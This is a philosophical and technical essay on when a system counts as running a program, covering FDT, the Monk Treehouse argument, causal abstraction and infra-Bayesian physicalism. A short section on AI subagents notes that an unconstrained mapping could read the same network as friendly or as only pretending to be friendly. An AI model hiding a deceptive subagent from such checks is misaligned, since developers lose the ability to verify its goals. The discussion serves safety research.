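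One way to make this precise is to measure the length of the mapping. According to the encyclopedia, Millhouse (2019) prefers mappings for which a short program can turn the physical description into the computational one, and the shorter the better. If a run has no pattern, a mapping for the rock has to list the label for every step, which can take a million bits for a million steps through two states. The rule for reading a processor's bits from its voltages stays the same length however many steps the processor runs.

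A short mapping can still make the clock count as running P, however. One such mapping is "Read the number of minutes past twelve, run P for that many steps, and label the clock with the state P has reached." It is barely longer than P, no matter how long the run is, but it does all the computing and uses the clock only to count steps. A definition could exclude it by requiring the mapping to be much shorter than P, or by forbidding mappings that take ever longer to work out as the run goes on. Somebody would have to choose a cut-off for either limit, and a mapping's length also depends on the language it is written in.

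A limit of this kind would rightly allow encrypted copies, because the key is short and decrypting a later state takes no longer than decrypting an earlier one. But it doesn't settle which of the two readings of the foreign calculator is correct, because flipping a minus sign adds almost nothing to a mapping.

The encyclopedia also describes a proposal by Anderson and Piccinini (2024), which limits what a mapping may reveal instead of how long it is. Knowing the exact physical state should tell an observer no more about the course of the computation than knowing the state's label does. The rock fails because its temperature shows whether this is the first 0 or the second, and the label "0" doesn't. The clock fails for the same reason, and the lazy machine with its recorder seems to as well.

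### Fixing what inputs and outputs mean

Putnam granted that people can't assign inputs and outputs as freely as internal states. The semantic account of computation goes further and counts only states that represent something. On this account rocks don't compute, assuming that their states represent nothing. It would also seem to settle the case of the calculators, since one could ask people in the foreign country what they mean by the sign. But the encyclopedia notes that if anybody can decide what a state represents, almost everything again computes almost everything.

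Schweizer argues that the definition should not involve representation. A device that computes OR outputs 0 only if both inputs are 0. If we swap the meanings of 0 and 1 without changing the device, it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is AND. Schweizer thinks two such interpretations are enough to show that there is no fact about which computation the device is really performing, even if Putnam was wrong about rocks.

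On the mechanistic account, a system computes only if it has parts organised for the purpose of processing signals according to a rule. This excludes rocks, and it would exclude the US economy unless something had organised the relevant part of it for computing. The account also allows a system to compute incorrectly. A faulty calculator that shows the wrong sum is failing to add, whereas on other accounts it is correctly computing some other function. An agent could therefore still treat a predictor as a copy despite an occasional fault. The drawback is that an accidental arrangement of matter would fail the test even if it reliably gave the agent's output for every input.

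### Demski's reply

In comments on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski concedes that the indeterminacy is a big challenge for FDT. He notes that the problem doesn't arise in some toy versions, such as modal UDT. He also says that decision theorists already accept something similar. To a Bayesian, the probabilities in a decision problem are subjective, and the facts about what would follow from a different output might be subjective too. But he adds that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

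The comparison with probability is weaker than it looks. Two people who start with different probabilities usually have to move closer together as they see more of the same evidence. Under the simple mapping account, two people who label a clock's states differently have no such reason to converge, because further observations of the clock never count against any labels. One of the repairs to the account would have to provide that reason.

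Demski also argues that he needs facts about which computations are running for purposes other than FDT. They bear on how an observer should reason about who and where it might be, and on whether an organism is suffering, if suffering depends on computation. This shows that the problem isn't unique to FDT, though not that it has a solution. People who deny that minds are computations, as Searle does, can also deny that they face the problem. Demski largely agrees with MacAskill about the US economy. He says that a successful account should not count one process as running very many algorithms, and he regards this requirement as one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

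### Which interpretation matters to a choice

Another commenter on the essay thinks that the problem at hand selects the interpretation. If a player says "one box" and the simulation says "une boîte", the player can simply compare the pair "one box, une boîte" with the pair "two boxes, deux boîtes". *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a forum post from July 2026, develops this idea. Two functions *f* and *g* count as the same if there is a reversible relabelling φ of inputs and outputs such that

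*g*(φ(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*x*))

for every input *x* that matters to the decision. For the calculators, φ leaves the typed sum alone and flips the sign of the result. The post's agent looks for relabellings that it can find, check and profit from, and follows CDT when there are none. Nobody, the post remarks, has yet proposed a plausible one between a person's brain and the US economy.

This makes the calculator example much less of a problem. Someone who imagines that 2 + 2 is 5 will expect the ordinary calculator to show 5 and the foreign one to show −5. The foreign display changes from −4 to −5 whatever the minus sign means. Similarly, the player in Newcomb's problem cares whether the opaque box is full if the player's algorithm outputs "take one box", not what the predictor's symbols mean.

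Interpretations can differ in more than notation if they group physical states differently. Chalmers accepts that one system can run several automata at once, and Shagrir examines whether other theories of implementation avoid this result. Consider a gate that works with three voltages:

| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | low | 0 | 0 |
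| Both high | high | 1 | 1 |
| Any other pair | middle | 0 | 1 |

The gate computes AND on the first reading and OR on the second. Both readings are short, stay the same for every input, and respect the gate's causal structure, so the repairs that require these properties don't rule out either one.

Suppose a player sees two lights and takes one box only if both are on, so it computes AND. The predictor feeds the gate a high voltage for each light that is on and a low voltage for each that is off, and a relay fills the opaque box according to the output. If the relay needs a high voltage, the box is full exactly when the player would take one box. If a middle voltage is enough, the box is also full when only one light is on and the player takes both boxes, so the predictor is computing OR. The relay therefore determines whether AND or OR is the relevant reading of the gate. The player's use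 of its own outputs fixes only what its own "1" does. What the predictor's output means for the decision depends on what that output causes, which the player can trace in its world model.

The agent's interests can't rule out far-fetched relabellings by themselves. The agent in *Pragmatic FDT* weights each relabelling by the probability that it holds, and adopts the one with the highest expected payoff. Suppose a far-fetched relabelling implies that the economy will be a trillion dollars richer if the agent leaves $1,000 in a box, and the agent values that money as its own. It will leave the $1,000 if it gives the relabelling a probability above one in a billion. The size of the payoff can't lower that probability, because only evidence can do that.

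Fixing the labels in advance helps the agent rule out false matches. When the robot supposes that its program ends in "presses red", the clock still reaches 12:02, and only the label on that position changes. In a real copy, the labels are already fixed, so a different output has to be a different physical event. On this test, the agent can ignore the clock, the wall and any part of the economy that matches its algorithm only under labels chosen to fit.

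But suppose part of the economy responded to every input just as the agent's algorithm would, under simple labels chosen beforehand. Under FDT, the agent should treat it like the aliens' calculator, which is also connected to the agent only by a shared function. MacAskill finds this absurd, and no definition of simulation will change his mind, because this is how FDT is meant to work.

A relay is less help to an agent that cares about its copies for their own sake. The agent can't use one to tell whether a copy inside a sealed computer is suffering, because the copy's output may have no effects.

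The repairs also don't answer MacAskill's objection that the problem extends to any account of dependence. They can show that two outputs match on every input, but not that one would change if the other did. Nearly everyone would say that if 2 + 2 were 5, then −(2 + 2) would be −5, but FDT lacks a general rule from which this follows.

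## Why can a real copy be impossible to isolate?

A common way to find out what depends on what is to change one thing and see what else changes, and an agent can do this inside its world model. If a region of the model responds to every change as program P would, it seems to run P. *Monk Treehouse*, by dranorter, argues that this test rejects some genuine copies, and that a test loose enough to accept them may also count empty air as a copy.

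### A definition by matching changes

Dranorter starts from a deliberately rough definition that treats P as a Turing machine. Someone could change its run at any step by moving the head, changing the state, or rewriting a symbol anywhere on the tape. The effects of these changes form a graph of which parts of the run influence which others, with some points marked as inputs and outputs. The world model provides a second graph. Its parts also have states that one can change in place, for instance by removing a group of atoms or altering the contents of a register. A region of the world simulates P if some mapping carries every change in the program's graph to a change in the world's graph with matching effects.

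The mapping between the world and the program's graph needn't be one to one. Many physical states may count as the same symbol, and a point in the graph may correspond to several parts of the world, because a symbol may be stored in more than one place.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an exact version of this idea, which researchers use to study neural networks. Let L be the detailed system and H the program, and let Run give the values that all the parts end up with. One mapping, τ, translates L's values into H's values, and another, ω, translates changes to L into changes to H. For every change *i* that ω covers, the definition requires

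τ(Run(L after *i*)) = Run(H after ω(*i*)).

If we change the detailed system, run it and translate the result into the program's terms, we must get the same values as if we had translated the change, applied it to the program and run the program.

Dranorter concedes that the rough definition has faults. In a Turing machine, nearly every effect passes through the head, so the definition would require a copy to pass its computation through a single point too. A large enough world with enough possible changes would also contain a match for P somewhere, which brings back the triviality arguments. Dranorter asks readers to imagine that the obvious problems are already fixed, because the treehouse is a problem for the repaired versions too.

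### The balanced treehouse

An order of monks has devoted itself to calculating P. They live in a gigantic treehouse and use a computer like an abacus, with heavy ceremonial stones as counters. Moving a stone could unbalance the house and bring it down, so when the monks built the house, they devised a second program, P′, which they run with other stones on the opposite side. P′ is different from P, but the monks have proved that the two sides will balance.

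Dranorter doesn't specify the programs, but a simple pair shows how this could work. P adds up the odd numbers in order. P′ counts the steps and squares the count. Each side keeps its latest result as a pile of stones and writes everything else in chalk.

| Step | P adds | P's pile | P′ multiplies | P′'s pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 3 × 3 | 9 |
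| 4 | 7 | 16 | 4 × 4 | 16 |

The first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², so the piles match at every step.

Suppose someone changes P's total at step 3 from 9 to 10. In the program's graph, the next total becomes 17 instead of 16. In the world, adding a tenth stone to the pile makes the house collapse, so there is no next total. Any other change to the pile has the same result. So by the definition, the monks aren't running P, even though they set out to run it.

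Dranorter calls this kind of obstacle a logical entanglement. The two piles stay equal without a rope or signal between them because each side follows its own rule, and a theorem guarantees that the results agree. A pile can physically hold ten stones, but the first three odd numbers can't add up to ten, so changing only one pile creates a mismatch that the monks' calculations would never produce.

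An agent that relied on such changes could badly misjudge its options. Suppose the monks run a robot's decision algorithm, which outputs "green" on the present input, and the robot considers pressing red. In the robot's model, moving the output stone makes the house collapse, so pressing red looks like a way to kill the monks. Yet the house stays up whenever the monks run the algorithm on an input that leads to "red".

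### Repairs and the computer from thin air

One repair is to add a tenth stone to P′'s pile too, as a counterweight. The house then survives step 3. At step 4, P adds 7 and reaches 17, but P′ multiplies 4 by 4 and reaches 16, so the house falls. Changing the count that P′ uses wouldn't help, because 17 isn't the square of any whole number. In dranorter's version, the repair disrupts P′, which then fails to balance P's next move.

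Someone could instead hide a weight on P′'s side without changing P′. One hidden stone balances the change from 9 to 10, because P's later totals are also one too high. But suppose someone changes the chalk mark that sets which number P adds next, so that P adds 9 at step 4 instead of 7, then 11, then 13. Its totals are now 18, 29 and 42, while P′ still gets 16, 25 and 36. The gap grows from 2 to 4 to 6, so no fixed weight can balance every step. A device that adjusted the weight each time would have to compute P's changed run itself.

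The remaining repair is for the test to add a scaffold whenever it changes a stone, one strong enough to hold up the house with any arrangement of stones. The monks then carry on from the changed total as P requires. But the changed states contain a large structure that the actual house lacks, and if a test may add a scaffold, it is unclear why it may not add a computer.

A patch of empty air can pass the test. One mapping pairs P's actual run with the air as it is, and pairs each changed run with the same patch if a computer suddenly appeared in it, running P from the changed state. Every change to P then has a match. Dranorter considers this even worse than the usual triviality problem.

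To exclude the air, dranorter suggests that a physical state should mean the same thing in a supposed run as in the actual one. The scaffold seems to satisfy this rule, because the number of stones in the pile still gives P's total. The air doesn't, because reading it the way one reads the computer gives no total. But it is hard to say how much the supposed run may differ from the actual one. One could argue that the monks are running P by imagining them with light tokens instead of stones, and dranorter thinks this change is almost as drastic as putting a computer into empty air. It still seems that the monks compute P and the air doesn't.

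Philosophers ran into both errors when they tried to define fragility. The simplest definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is that a thing is fragile if it would break if struck. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) imagines a sorcerer who would make a fragile glass unbreakable the instant anything struck it. The glass is fragile, but it wouldn't break if struck. Conversely, a test can give a thing a disposition it didn't have before, just as the test adds a computer to the air.

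Lewis's solution is to ask what would happen if the glass were struck but kept, for long enough, the property that makes it fragile. Similarly, if someone moved a stone and the monks and their abacus stayed in working order for long enough, the monks would take the step that P prescribes. Lewis allows suppositions this far-fetched. The air fails this test because it has no working parts to keep in order. This approach therefore classifies both cases correctly, but the robot can't use it to work out what would happen in the rest of the world if its algorithm output "red".

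A similar but more realistic case than the air is a machine that only replays a fixed series of changes, but would behave like a Turing machine if circumstances were different, say because a standby computer would take over. The philosopher Tim Maudlin used such a machine, Olympia, to argue that consciousness isn't computation. *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, a reply to Maudlin, puts these machines in a different class from Turing machines. It holds that interventions should act on a machine's basic operations, so adding a standby computer isn't enough to make something a Turing machine. But the monks' basic operation is placing a stone, and changing that operation brings the house down.

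### Monks who correct each other

Suppose a definition kept the treehouse standing and excluded the air. The monks would still keep records, check every move, and look for theorems that provide further checks. If someone changed a stone, they would notice and put it back. If the change also altered their beliefs about the stone, they would discover contradictions in their mathematics, lose faith and abandon the calculation.

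Such changes are hard to hide, as an old check on addition shows. Add up the digits of each number, and repeat until one digit is left. This gives 6 for 6288 and 4 for 1048, and 6 + 4 = 10, which gives 1. The correct sum, 7336, also gives 1. If someone changes the sum to 7337, the result is 2, so the monks know something is wrong. A change to 7345 would pass this check, but a monk who looked only at the last digits would catch it. Neither check calculates 6288 + 1048, so a search for simulations of the addition would miss both.

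According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's solution handles the sorcerer but apparently not packing material, which stops a glass from breaking while leaving its structure intact. Monks who put a stone back are also in perfect working order, so the solution doesn't help with them either. Some philosophers reply that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck without its packing, not simply when struck. The matching test for the monks would remove the checkers and then change the stone. But the same monks may both calculate and check, so there may be no separate checkers to remove. Philosophers also dispute whether an obstacle of this kind can be part of the thing itself. Kittle (2015) describes one proposed example, a strong man who loses his strength whenever he touches something heavy.

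Engineers build the same kind of protection into computers that must not fail. Suppose three units run the obedient robot's program, and the robot presses whichever button the majority chooses. The lamp is green:

| Units changed to "red" | Votes for green | Votes for red | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0 | green |
| one | 2 | 1 | green |
| two | 1 | 2 | red |
| three | 0 | 3 | red |

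If an agent changes one unit at a time, the other units always outvote the changed one and press the green button, so the agent may conclude that none of the units matters. If the outvoted unit also copies the majority's answer after every vote, the change disappears.

To match a change in the program, the agent has to treat the three units as one part and change them together. The definition allows this because a point in the program's graph may correspond to several parts of the world. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes a change to only some of these parts as a partial intervention. But the agent can't group the three units until it has recognised them all.

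Dranorter reaches a similar conclusion about the monks. It might work to find every time a monk calculates the stone's position, before or after the move, and change all these calculations together. But then, to find one simulation of P, the agent would have to find practically all of them, or at least all that might interact, so a test for finding copies would work only for an agent that had already found them.

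### Changing several things at once

Geiger and colleagues work out how coordinated changes could serve as the test. In their example, the task is to tell whether two pairs of pictures are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. One circuit checks each pair and compares the two results. Another also checks the first pair, but computes the final answer separately, in one step, from all four pictures.

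No single part of the second circuit records whether the second pair matches, but one can infer it from the circuit's check of the first pair and its final answer. The second pair matches exactly when these are both "yes" or both "no". To see what the circuit would do if it treated the first pair as matching when it doesn't, one has to set the check to "yes" and also replace the rule for the final answer with one that looks only at the second pair. Changing the check alone has no effect on the final answer, because the circuit doesn't use the check to compute it. The two changes together have the same effect as a single change in the first circuit.

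The treehouse can pass a test of this kind. When changing 9 to 10, one would also change P′'s rule from *n*² to *n*² + 1, and the house would stay balanced at every later step. For the changed chalk mark, the rule from step 4 on would be *n*² + 2(*n* − 3). No scaffold is needed, but whoever chooses these rules must know about P′ and understand the theorem that connects it to P.

Such packages of changes need a limit on their complexity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions one can map any neural network to any algorithm. As Geiger and colleagues explain, one of these assumptions is that the network already gives the algorithm's output for every input. The theorem is therefore a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how a system computes a function,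 but less of a problem for an agent that only wants to know whether the system computes the same function.

In practice, a modest limit can be enough. In a network trained on the task with the two pairs, researchers found no group of units matching an inner step of the first circuit. They found the steps after rotating the coordinates they used to describe a layer's activity. By contrast, Sutter and colleagues proved that the contrived mappings exist but had great difficulty finding them in experiments. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to count even a contrived mapping as a genuine implementation, but they doubt it would help predict what the network does with new inputs.

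### What the argument leaves standing

The treehouse is a counterexample to definitions that use changes to single parts as the test. Chalmers's definition, at least as he states it, is one of these, because it requires that the parts of a state can vary independently. He points out that without any such condition, a program's internal structure would place no further constraint on a system.

The argument relies on readers agreeing that the monks run P and the air doesn't, so it doesn't show that there is no fact about what the monks are computing. The post's author, dranorter, expects that a suitable definition of simulation exists.

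The argument also doesn't rule out tests that change only the inputs. If the monks start both programs on another input, the house stays balanced, and we can compare their result with P's. Matching results on many inputs are good evidence that the programs compute P's function. But the robot wants to suppose a different output on the same input, which it can't do by changing the input.

The agent can also still use a copy in the weaker way, by assuming only that the outputs are equal. A robot that knows the monks faithfully run its algorithm doesn't have to move a stone, as long as its model represents the house as a single object with one output. If the model includes every stone, the robot also needs the monks' theorem, so that P′'s pile changes along with P's.

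Error correction prevents a change to one unit from altering the output, but it also makes this assumption more reliable. If each of the three units fails independently once in 100 runs, at least two fail in the same run only about three times in 10,000. This gives the agent better grounds for expecting the computer's output to match its own.

### Subagents inside an AI design

Dranorter has a second use for a definition of simulation. Suppose developers have a mathematical description of an AI system they are considering building. They know it has various safety and transparency properties, but these cover only beliefs stored in a specified format and actions taken through a specified channel. The developers want to know whether the system would give rise to subagents, agents that run inside it, and whether those would share the goals of the system and of the developers. They could try to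 prove which programs the system's parts can simulate.

A subagent could be as entangled with the rest of the system as the monks' stones are with their house. If several parts carry out its reasoning and correct one another, changing one of them would have no lasting effect, and the developers might conclude that there was no subagent. So a search that relies on local changes provides little reassurance when it finds nothing.

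The developers want to know what a subagent would try to do, not to coordinate their choices with it, so assuming equal outputs doesn't help them. They also have no single program to look for, whereas a deciding agent can start from its own. Because they need to know how the system reaches its outputs, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues affects them directly. With no limit on the mapping, they could find both a friendly algorithm and one that only pretends to be friendly in the same network, provided the two give the same outputs on the inputs the developers consider.

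## Can an agent work out which programs its universe is running?

The monks' treehouse collapses because the test moves a stone and leaves the rest of mathematics as it was. An agent could instead suppose that a program has a different output and ask how the whole universe would then look. In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel built a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism on this idea. In *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the theory's main definition, put informally, is that a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different.

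The agent applies this definition to its own source code. Suppose it wants to know whether a theory of physics predicts that it will see a red room. It takes its own program with "red room" as the input and considers two possible outputs, lifting the left hand or lifting the right. If the theory implies that the physical world would differ depending on the output, the universe runs the agent's program on that input, so the agent exists there and sees a red room. If the output makes no difference for any input, the agent doesn't exist in that universe and can more or less ignore it.

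### Why the agent searches for itself

Kosoy and Appel wanted to replace agents like AIXI, whose hypotheses predict what the agent will observe. A theory of particles can't predict this without bridge rules, which translate particles into camera pixels and the agent's commands into movements. Bridge rules are long and messy, which is a problem for an agent that prefers simple hypotheses.

Kosoy's example is a towel thrown over the agent's camera. The agent might consider the hypothesis that physics is normal unless every pixel is black, in which case a constant of nature changes. This exception takes only a few words to state in terms of pixels, so the agent gives it a substantial probability. But a covered camera is a very complicated arrangement of particles, and a law of nature that depended on it would be highly contrived. Kosoy therefore wants hypotheses that describe the universe without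 reference to any observer. The agent then looks for its own program in the universe a hypothesis describes to find out what that hypothesis predicts for it.

### Beliefs without a single probability

The "infra-Bayesian" part of the name means that the agent represents its beliefs as a set of probability distributions, whereas an ordinary Bayesian has only one. The agent judges each choice by the worst expected result in the set. This lets it represent Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty without probabilities attached.

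Suppose an agent sees one bit a day. It has good hypotheses about the even days and knows nothing about the odd ones. A Bayesian must still choose probabilities for the odd days, and might treat those bits as fair coin tosses. Kosoy says that if two thirds of them are actually 0, this wrong assumption can prevent the agent from learning the pattern on the even days too. An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid choosing probabilities for the odd days by including every distribution for them in its set. An embedded agent needs to be able to leave parts of its world unspecified because it is too small to hold a complete description of it.

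Kosoy and Appel represent a belief as a set of contributions. A contribution assigns each possibility a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to at most 1. The set must include its own limits, every mixture of its members, and every contribution whose weights are all less than or equal to those of some member. If *f*(*x*) is the loss in case *x*, the expected loss under a belief Θ is the largest value of Σ θ(*x*) *f*(*x*) over all contributions θ in Θ.

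### The bridge transform

The theory has four ingredients:

- Γ is a finite set of computational universes. Each one assigns an output to every program the agent is interested in. One of them may have 7 × 9 equal to 63 and another may have it equal to 16. Programs that never stop get an output as well, which does no harm because no observation could contradict it.
- Φ is a finite set of physical states, each of which can be an entire history of the universe. Different hypotheses may describe these states in different terms, such as particles or fields.
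- Θ is a belief about pairs from Γ × Φ. It is a joint belief about mathematics and physics, so it can link the number on a calculator's display to the output of a program.
- α is a subset of Γ, made up of the computational universes that are compatible with a physical history. If they all have 7 × 9 equal to 63, the history settles that calculation and the universe runs it. If they disagree, nothing in the history depends on the answer.

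The set of all such subsets is written 2^Γ, and elΓ stands for the pairs (*y*, α) in which *y* is a member of α. The bridge transform turns a belief Θ about Γ × Φ into a belief about Γ × 2^Γ × Φ, and so adds information about which programs run. A contribution θ belongs to the transform of Θ if and only if it meets two conditions:

```
supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ
pr[Γ×Φ] χ[elΓ×Φ] (s × id[2^Γ×Φ])∗ θ ∈ Θ    for every s: Γ → Γ
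```

Under the first condition, θ gives weight only to triples (*y*, α, *x*) in which *y* belongs to α, so the true computational universe is always compatible with the physical history. The second condition is easiest to read from right to left:

1. Choose any function *s* that replaces computational universes with others. In every triple, change *y* to *s*(*y*) and leave α and *x* alone.
2. Discard every triple in which *s*(*y*) is not in α.
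3. Drop α from the remaining triples, which leaves weights on pairs of a computational universe and a physical state.
4. Check that these weights form a contribution that Θ contains.

If a physical history doesn't determine which of two computational universes is the true one, the agent must be able to swap them without contradicting its beliefs.

### A slip of paper

Suppose a single program outputs 0 or 1, so Γ has two elements, and the entire physical world is a slip of paper. In the first case, the slip records the output. Θ then allows output 0 with a slip reading "0" and output 1 with a slip reading "1", and assigns no probabilities to these combinations.

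In every triple that passes the test, α has only one member, so the program runs. A triple in which the program failed to run would be one such as (0, {0, 1}, "0"), where the slip reads "0" but both outputs are compatible with the physical history. If *s* changes every output to 1, this triple becomes (1, {0, 1}, "0"), which step 2 keeps because 1 is in {0, 1}. Dropping α then leaves output 1 with a slip reading "0", which Θ excludes, so the original triple gets no weight. The triple (0, {0}, "0") passes the test because changing its output to 1 gives a triple that step 2 discards.

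Now suppose the slip is blank whatever the program outputs. Changing the output then leaves a pair that Θ allows, so the triple (0, {0, 1}, blank) passes and the program may not be running. But (0, {0}, blank) also passes, so the program may be running. An agent can use the transform to establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't.

There are also cases in between. Suppose the slip shows the right digit with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1:

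| Program's output | Slip reads "0" | Slip reads "1" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If a contribution gives some weight to the program not running and the slip reading "0", *s* can move all of that weight to output 0 or all of it to output 1. The weight must fit within both rows, so it can't exceed 0.1. The same limit applies to a slip that reads "1", so the program fails to run with probability at most 0.2. Kosoy and Appel prove that, in general, this maximum equals the overlap between the two distributions.

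### Why one probability distribution is not enough

An ordinary Bayesian gets a strange result from the same test. Suppose the slip is blank and the agent gives each output a probability of 1/2. Let *r*₀ be the weight on the program running and outputting 0, *r*₁ the weight on its running and outputting 1, and *u* the weight on its not running. If *s* changes every output to 0, the weight *r*₀ + *u* ends up on output 0, where Θ allows at most 1/2. Changing every output to 1 gives a similar limit:

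- *r*₀ + *u* ≤ 1/2
- *r*₁ + *u* ≤ 1/2

Adding these gives *r*₀ + *r*₁ + 2*u* ≤ 1. If the three weights account for all of the probability, they add up to 1, so *u* must be 0 and the program runs even though the slip is blank. A contribution can give weight to the program not running only if it leaves out some of the probability.

The problem is that the agent assigns probabilities to the output itself. Swapping the outputs contradicts those probabilities, even if it changes nothing physical. An agent that is certain that 2 + 2 is 4 has the same problem, because any other sum contradicts its beliefs whatever the world looks like. Nearly every program therefore always counts as running for a Bayesian agent. If the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output, both limits rise from 1/2 to 1, and *u* can be as high as 1.

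The agent also needs Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour. To suppose that it presses the red button, it keeps only the contributions that put all their weight on universes in which its program outputs "red". Say pressing red causes a loss of 10, pressing green causes a loss of 1, and a Bayesian agent is 99% sure it will press green. The contributions it keeps for red have a total weight of at most 0.01, so red has an expected loss of 0.1, while green has an expected loss of 0.99. The agent presses red, because an act it considers unlikely seems to have almost no expected loss. With Knightian uncertainty, some contributions put a weight of 1 on red and others put a weight of 1 on green. The expected losses are then 10 and 1, and the agent presses green.

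### How the agent chooses

The agent chooses a policy, which gives an act for every history of acts and observations it might have. It has a prior over many hypotheses, each with its own Φ, and a loss function *L*(*y*, α) that depends only on what programs output and which of them run. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis.
2. It drops the physical states, which leaves every hypothesis in the same terms, and mixes the results according to the prior.
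3. For each policy, it keeps the contributions that put all their weight on cases consistent with its program following that policy.
4. It works out the worst expected loss among these contributions, and adopts the policy for which this is lowest.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, suppose that Θ contains only histories in which both players do what the agent's program outputs. Let the loss be 5 minus the agent's payoff. The agent will later observe its payoff, so the payoff is one of the inputs on which the universe runs the agent's program. If the program outputs "cooperate", the loss is 2, and if it outputs "defect", the loss is 4, so the agent cooperates without having to identify its twin.

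Step 3 contains a restriction that updateless decision theory lacks. Somebody could run the agent's program with a false memory, such as a memory of pressing a button it would never have pressed. Kosoy told Filan that an agent that held itself responsible for such runs could not trust its memory, and so could never learn anything with certainty. Her agent therefore holds itself responsible for what it does after a history only if the universe has also run its program on every earlier part of that history, with the outputs that the history records. A dreamless sleep doesn't violate this condition, because the sequence of acts and observations resumes where it stopped. The agent also disregards histories in which its computer has given it false results.

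A loss function of this kind can cover much more than the agent's own experience. Kosoy's agent can care about another person by caring whether the universe runs that person's program. An agent that wants diamonds can choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition, and then care whether the universe runs the computations that make up a world with many diamonds. It then doesn't have to find diamonds among the unlabelled parts of a world model. However, the agent values a simulated diamond as much as any other. Kosoy accepts this and thinks some people may find it liberating.

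The loss can't depend on how many copies of a program there are. In Kosoy's example, two servers in different rooms run the same AI system, which looks like two copies. She then moves the servers into one room, and finally replaces them with a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against cosmic rays. It's unclear at which point two copies become one, and the count is just as unclear for a computer with thicker wires. In her theory, the universe either runs the agent's program on a given input or doesn't. An agent can still have several versions that see different things, such as one in a red room and one in a green room.

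### The monotonicity principle

The original transform never rules out that a program is running, so Kosoy and Appel's agents can't try to prevent one from running. Suppose an agent assigns a loss of 1 if some program runs and 0 if it doesn't. Whatever the agent does, the worst case is that the program runs, so every policy has an expected loss of 1 and the preference has no effect. Preferences make a difference only if they never rank running more programs as worse. Kosoy and Appel call this restriction the monotonicity principle.

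Kosoy defends the one-sidedness of the transform by pointing out that any description of the world may leave out detail. A universe described in terms of tennis balls may contain bacteria, and one described in terms of quantum fields may contain something smaller. The finer detail might run programs that the coarse description doesn't show. An agent can therefore discover that a program is running by learning more detail, but it can't prove that a program isn't running, however much detail it learns.

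The principle has odd consequences for a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Its loss must be greatest if it has neither experience and smallest if it has both, however unpleasant the green room is. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome for the agent, and an extra copy of it can never increase its loss. Kosoy and Appel's loss function for selfish agents counts only the best-off copy, so if one copy has a loss of 1 and another a loss of 9, the agent's loss is 1. For an agent that cares about the whole world, destroying everything is the worst outcome, and adding a separate world full of misery does not increase its loss.

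Many people would say that some lives are worse than no life, so the principle seems to exclude ordinary human values. Kosoy calls the principle the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework. The response she and Appel found most plausible is that humans aren't perfect physicalists, since there was no evolutionary pressure to make them so. Another is that an agent can never be certain that death is the end, and the chance of some afterlife would make death better than the worst case. They also considered accepting the principle as it stands.

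They argued that the principle might do little damage in practice, even in an AI system that had otherwise learned its user's values. Such a system would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and a future worse than nothing, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. It could also go wrong if it had a reason to create several separate worlds. For example, it might try to satisfy two users by making a world for each, and overlook that one user's world contains things the other finds horrifying.

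### A transform that can rule programs out

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents the framework as a mathematical version of the view that a thing exists if the universe runs a particular computation, anywhere and in any way. In this version, an agent can conclude that a program isn't running. In effect, a program runs only if the agent's beliefs contain a reason why it must. To achieve this, the conservative bridge transform keeps only those contributions to the original bridge transform in which the sets α are as large as possible. It then adds whatever the functions *s* produce from these, along with mixtures, limits and smaller contributions.

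With the blank slip, the conservative transform keeps {0, 1} and drops {0} and {1}, so the program definitely doesn't run. The agent can now prefer that the program not run, and the monotonicity principle no longer applies. A selfish agent with several copies can also care about copies other than the best-off one.

Some programs still have to run because others do. If the output of program P determines whether the universe runs program Q, and P has two possible outputs, the universe must run P. For example, a predictor that simulates the robot only if a long calculation gives an even number has to find out whether the number is even.

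With this change, learning more can add a possibility that the agent had already excluded. Suppose the slip is blank and the agent doesn't know the program's output. The conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. The agent then becomes certain, by pure reasoning, that the output is 0. Its beliefs now exclude output 1, so {0, 1} fails the test and only {0} remains. The transform now implies that the program is running, although the slip is still blank. This can't happen under the original transform, because running was always a possibility.

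Kosoy thinks part of the old asymmetry remains. An agent can learn with confidence that a program is running, but it can't be as confident that one isn't. This limits the guarantees anyone can prove about its learning.

### A test on quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is a hard test for the theory, because physicists agree on how to predict measurements but disagree on what the predictions describe. The Born rule gives the probability of each result of any single measurement. Some quantities, such as a particle's position and momentum, have no joint distribution in quantum mechanics. On the Copenhagen interpretation, each observation collapses the physical state into one that fits the result, while on the many-worlds interpretation there is no collapse and all the results occur, in different branches of the world.

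*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the bridge transform to a toy universe made up of an agent with a memory tape and an environment. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy. For each policy, every measurable quantity of the whole universe takes a value with probabilities given by the Born rule. Knightian uncertainty also covers the correlations between these quantities. The transform then gives the histories in which the universe runs the agent's program.

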